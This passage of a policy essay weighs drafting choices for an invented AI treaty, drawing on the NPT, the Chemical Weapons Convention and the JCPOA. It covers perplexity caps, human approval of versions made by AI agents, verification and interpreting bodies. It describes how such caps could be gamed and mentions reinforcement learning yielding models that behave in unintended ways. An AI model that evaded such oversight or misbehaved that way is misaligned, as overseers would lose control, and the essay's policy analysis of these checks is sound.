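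The operative articles then allow parties to train small models without asking permission. Research on specific applications, including medical diagnostics and drug discovery, is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A technical body may also exempt medical technology from the training limits.

This wording would be hard to apply to the invented laboratory. Its models have a permitted use, but its agents may discover training methods that work for any model. Scher and colleagues would restrict improvements in how general-purpose systems are trained, so the parties would have to ask whether a method discovered on medical scans counts as one. The draft at least gives a research division the power to "interpret and clarify" the boundary.

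*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, to support a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Both drafts put restraint first. Governments that regard access to AI as a right would probably push for an equivalent of the NPT's Article IV during negotiations, as non-nuclear states pushed for the original in 1967.

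### Seven drafting choices

Negotiators have several ways to reduce the uncertainty. The clauses in this table are invented, like the treaty they would amend.

| Choice | Possible clause | NPT episode that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Name the disputed activity | Article 1 covers AI agents that design or run the training of another model | The ban on civil nuclear explosives |
| Set a number that can change | No more than one new version between approvals | Iran's 2026 argument that the NPT has no ceiling |
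| Define the ban by purpose | Automated research is lawful for medical purposes if its scale fits them | William Foster's 1968 test |
| Require verified compliance | The right applies while inspectors can confirm compliance | The loss of inspections in Iran after June 2025 |
| Appoint an interpreter | A technical body decides what counts as approval | The 2026 review conference |
| Set an end date | For five years, people will approve each version in advance, whatever rights the parties have | The JCPOA |
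| Share the benefits | Parties that refrain receive medical models built elsewhere | The promised services under the NPT's Article V |

### Naming the activity

In Article II, the NPT's drafters explicitly banned non-nuclear-weapon states from making any nuclear explosive device, which ended the argument over civil nuclear explosives. Since then, no such state has had a serious case under the treaty for building one. India called its 1974 test peaceful, but it had never joined the treaty. The drafters did not mention enrichment, and governments still disagree about whether states have a right to it.

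Some states stayed out as a result. Brazil, which objected to the ban on civil nuclear explosives among other things, did not join until 1998. Naming automated AI research in a treaty would carry a similar risk, because the states whose laboratories do most of this research are the ones whose participation matters most.

Names also go out of date faster in AI than in nuclear technology. Uranium enrichment was the same activity in 2026 as in 1968, though with better machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to invent methods outside the definition. They therefore list the methods covered, from model architectures to data generation, and add that the list isn't complete. An open-ended list can cover new methods, but it brings back some of the vagueness that naming should remove.

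### A number that can change

If the NPT had capped enrichment, Iran could not have relied in 2026 on the lack of a cap. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that numerical caps prevent disputes over "differing interpretations of qualitative language". They cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

It is hard to find the right thing to count. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing at random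 among eight options. A better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called loss, and measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers would not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. OpenAI's leaders took up the idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit it, so a right and a red line can appeal to the same purpose. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what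 would happen to a company that ignored it.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports them, with figures, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). One objection is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model later learns through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and so looked more advanced, but it scored 137 against o3's 149. A loss limit set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

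The same problem appears over longer periods. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A pretraining limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all the progress between the two.

Kaplan also objects that developers could worsen a model's score without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Because the model gives Z a probability of zero, and −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite and it would comply with any cap. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might struggle to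 tell whether an unusual way of dividing text into pieces was a trick or just a design decision.

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments, and 凤凰网 reports the company's evidence that flawed environments contributed to recent incidents.

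These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but they don't rule out numerical limits in general. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms and still favour the proposal, because companies could start with a crude standard and amend it later. Uranium was an easier case because enrichment is a physical property that any competent laboratory can measure, whereas perplexity depends on the test data and on how each company's model divides up text.

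A perplexity cap also wouldn't restrict the invented laboratory, because its medical models might predict ordinary text badly even while its agents improved them without supervision. Counting new versions between approvals would come closer to measuring what Article 1 is about. Two of the quantities that Anthropic proposes to publish would also come closer, namely the share of AI research that AI performs and how well people oversee its agents. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan's own proposal also includes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research.

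People also tend to read a limit as permission for anything below it. António Guterres treated what was probably the JCPOA's temporary cap as a general right to enrich up to about that level. Negotiators should expect governments to read an AI threshold the same way, and should decide in advance whether they intend that. Scher and colleagues make the permission explicit, writing that parties "may conduct" training below 10²² floating-point operations (the basic calculations a chip performs) without oversight or approval.

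### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemicals according to their intended use. Its Article II counts toxic chemicals as weapons unless a party intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and law enforcement. A city may therefore keep chlorine to purify its water but not to fill artillery shells.

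Foster's test for the NPT also depends on purpose, but the NPT has no equivalent of the words "types and quantities", which let inspectors check a declared purpose against something they can measure. If the NPT contained those words, Iran's critics could have argued that 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% was inconsistent with any civilian programme Iran had described, without having to prove that Iran intended to build a bomb.

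For the invented laboratory, the equivalent test is whether the scale of the automated research fits the making of scan readers. If the agents used fifty times the computing power of comparable medical projects, or trained on large amounts of computer code, the government would have to explain why. This test is probably the most useful thing an AI treaty could borrow from the Convention. It works less well for AI, though, because a chemical attack needs a certain amount of the chemical, whereas the agents could discover a better training method on a small medical model and somebody else could apply it to a large general one.

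Lists of permitted purposes also cause disputes. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. Governments then argued for years about whether the Convention's exception for law enforcement covered such chemicals. In 2021 its members voted, over Russia's opposition, that the exception did not cover using them as aerosols. The NPT's review conferences have never voted on a question like that. But a state that loses a vote hasn't agreed to the interpretation, so the decision carries less weight than a consensus would.

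The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues doesn't require proof of intent. If a project exceeds the training limits without authorisation, the parties "shall" assume that it aims at superintelligence. Eldon Greenberg proposed a similar presumption for plutonium, but he tried to read it into a treaty that doesn't contain it. States that signed this draft would have accepted the presumption explicitly, which removes the main objection to Greenberg's version. However, they would also formally have to treat a hospital that exceeded the limit by mistake like a state trying to build a superintelligence.

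### A right that depends on verified compliance

An AI treaty could protect a state's AI development only while inspectors can confirm that the state is keeping its promises. This would tie protection to verification more closely than the NPT's Article IV does.

The loss of inspections in Iran after the strikes of June 2025 suggests a danger in making rights depend on verification. If Iran's rights had depended on it, other states could have ended them by bombing the sites where inspectors worked. But without such a condition, Iran could keep inspectors out and still insist on its rights.

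An AI agreement could help avoid this dispute by separating a halt to an activity from the loss of the right to it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, operators must switch off AI chips whenever the technical body can't get enough assurance about their use, whoever is at fault. This is tolerable as a safety measure because the chips can go back on once inspectors return. Taking away the right itself is a penalty, so it should require a finding of fault, and the agreement should state how the right can be regained, which the NPT does not do.

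Such a clause is useful only to the extent that inspectors can check compliance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that nobody has comparable methods for detecting harmful outcomes from AI in advance. Research into the inner workings of models has not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept. Negotiators can avoid some of this problem by choosing rules that don't depend on such evidence. For example, inspectors can use reliable, dated records to check whether a person approved a version before training began, without needing to understand how the model works.

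### Somebody to interpret the words

The NPT leaves interpretation to its parties, and the 2026 review conference showed how hard it is for them to agree. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a research division would answer questions from parties, organisations and individual researchers about the boundary of restricted research. The invented laboratory could have asked it whether a monthly signature was enough. A party with a complaint about another would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and a clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

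An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would sit above the technical body. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. This might be realistic, since neither country is likely to let the other, or a majority of smaller states, decide what its laboratories may do. But it would give two governments more control over AI than the five nuclear-weapon states have over peaceful nuclear energy. Other states could reasonably ask why they should join. The council would also be least useful when its members disagreed, as the Security Council was over Iran in 2026.

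The outcome of a deadlock therefore matters a great deal. Under the snapback procedure for Iran, deadlock in the Security Council favoured restriction. In the AI draft, the head of the technical body can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so deadlock would favour whichever member wanted the looser rule.

The draft is weakest on the use of force. Its Article XII lets a party use cyberattacks or military strikes against AI projects as a last resort, on "credible evidence" of a violation, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent. Since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself. In the invented case, a powerful neighbour could bomb the laboratory's data centre because it disagreed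 about the word "approval". An interpreter can prevent a dispute like the one over Iran only if states have to wait for its answer before using force.

### A deal with an end date

The invented governments could follow the example of the JCPOA, which limited Iran's conduct for a time without deciding whether it had a right to enrich. They would agree that for the next five years people must approve each new version, and that this agreement doesn't change any government's view of Article 2.

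Temporary limits suit AI better than enrichment in one way, because any AI rule will need rewriting within a few years anyway. They also carry a risk that Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Developers forbidden to train stronger models could keep discovering better methods, then apply them all at once when the limit ended. American critics of the JCPOA similarly worried about what Iran would be free to build after 2031, though Iran would have needed time to install the centrifuges.

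Pachocki's proposed limit would end when people can monitor AI well enough, rather than on a set date. That answers the complaint that a limit might expire while the danger remains, but somebody has to decide when monitoring is good enough, and Larsen and colleagues note that he doesn't say who. Parties that trust no one to make that decision would do better with a short, renewable fixed term, because nobody has to judge whether a date has arrived.

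### Benefits in exchange for restraint

Article V of the NPT promised states access to nuclear explosions for civil uses, but these services were never provided. Exporters and buyers still argue about what the exchange of nuclear technology in Article IV(2) includes. A promise of benefits needs to specify a benefit that exists, who will provide it and what the recipient can do if it doesn't arrive.

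The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues offers parties chips more than models. Parties can buy AI chips with a presumption of approval and run them under monitoring, while sales to outsiders face a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, which need the council's consensus even when the buyer is a party. Exporters of nuclear technology make the same distinction when they sell reactor fuel but not centrifuges, so states would have the same complaint, that they could use AI but would depend on others for the means to produce it.

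In the invented case, the laboratory's government might give up automated research in return for medical models from abroad. It would want to know what would happen if the supplier withdrew them during an unrelated dispute. A copy on its own computers would protect it better than access through a foreign company's website. AI is easier than uranium in this respect, because a supplier only has to hand over a finished model once, whereas a reactor needs new fuel every year or two.

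### A better version of the invented treaty

One treaty could combine several of these choices. A revised Article 1 might forbid parties to let AI agents use more than a stated amount of computing to train or modify a model unless a named person has approved that version beforehand and has the means to stop it. A technical body would revise the amount and answer questions about the article within 30 days, and parties could not take measures against each other until it had answered. Article 2 would say only that the treaty leaves parties free to do what it doesn't prohibit.

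The laboratory would then need six approvals a month instead of one. Its government could no longer argue that the agents weren't improving "themselves", nor could its critics argue that the rule forbade medical research by AI as such. The laboratory could still get around the rule by splitting its training into pieces below the limit, which inspectors could look for. The named person could also approve every version without reading anything, and no wording of the rule will prevent that.

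### Where the nuclear comparison is weak

**Private firms build AI.** Companies train most of the leading models, so a treaty between governments would have to restrict companies too. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists this need as a similarity between AI and nuclear arms control, and private firms also enrich uranium. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to bind its companies to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that it keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. Precise definitions matter even more for AI, because a company's lawyers will look for the limits of a rule as carefully as any foreign ministry.

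**Software copies easily.** This objection is stronger. Iran's stockpile grows only if Iran enriches more uranium, and inspectors can watch operators dilute it. But once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can remove every copy. Scher and colleagues concede this for existing models, 50 to 100 of which already exceeded their main limit by mid-2025, and try only to prevent large modifications to them. The nuclear lessons about accounting for stockpiles and restoring limits after a breach therefore don't apply to models. They may still apply to chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make.

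**Capabilities change faster than treaties.** Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. The NPT took about four and a half years from the first American draft to entry into force, and in that time the computing needed would fall by a factor of about 140. Their draft treaty sets its ban on training at 10²⁴ operations. A model that required that much when negotiations began would need about 7 × 10²¹ when the treaty took effect, which is below the level at which their monitoring starts.

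Their answer is to restrict research into better methods as well, which makes the treaty much more intrusive and brings back the problem of telling medical research from general research. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) also lists adapting to rapid technological change among the lessons of earlier security agreements. A fixed number in a treaty does not answer this objection. This strengthens the case for an interpreter who can change the number, since an amendment procedure like the NPT's would be far too slow.

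**States may not accept the checks**, and no drafting technique helps with this. Baker thought in 2023 that governments were probably less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was a fairly low priority, though he expected this might change. By late 2026 neither the United States nor China had signed even the Paris Call, which sets no common limits that would need verifying.

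**Agreement may require ambiguity.** Vague wording probably helped the NPT attract parties, and a vague AI treaty that includes the leading AI states may be better than a clear one without them.

However, it matters which part of an agreement is vague. The JCPOA was vague about Iran's right to enrich but set exact limits on enrichment, so inspectors could tell whether Iran was complying without knowing what Article IV meant. The NPT is vague about both the right and how far a state may go towards a bomb. Governments that can't agree on whether there is a right to develop AI could leave that question open and still specify who must approve a new model, and when. If they can't agree on those rules either, they don't have a red line yet, and a clause about peaceful purposes would only hide that.
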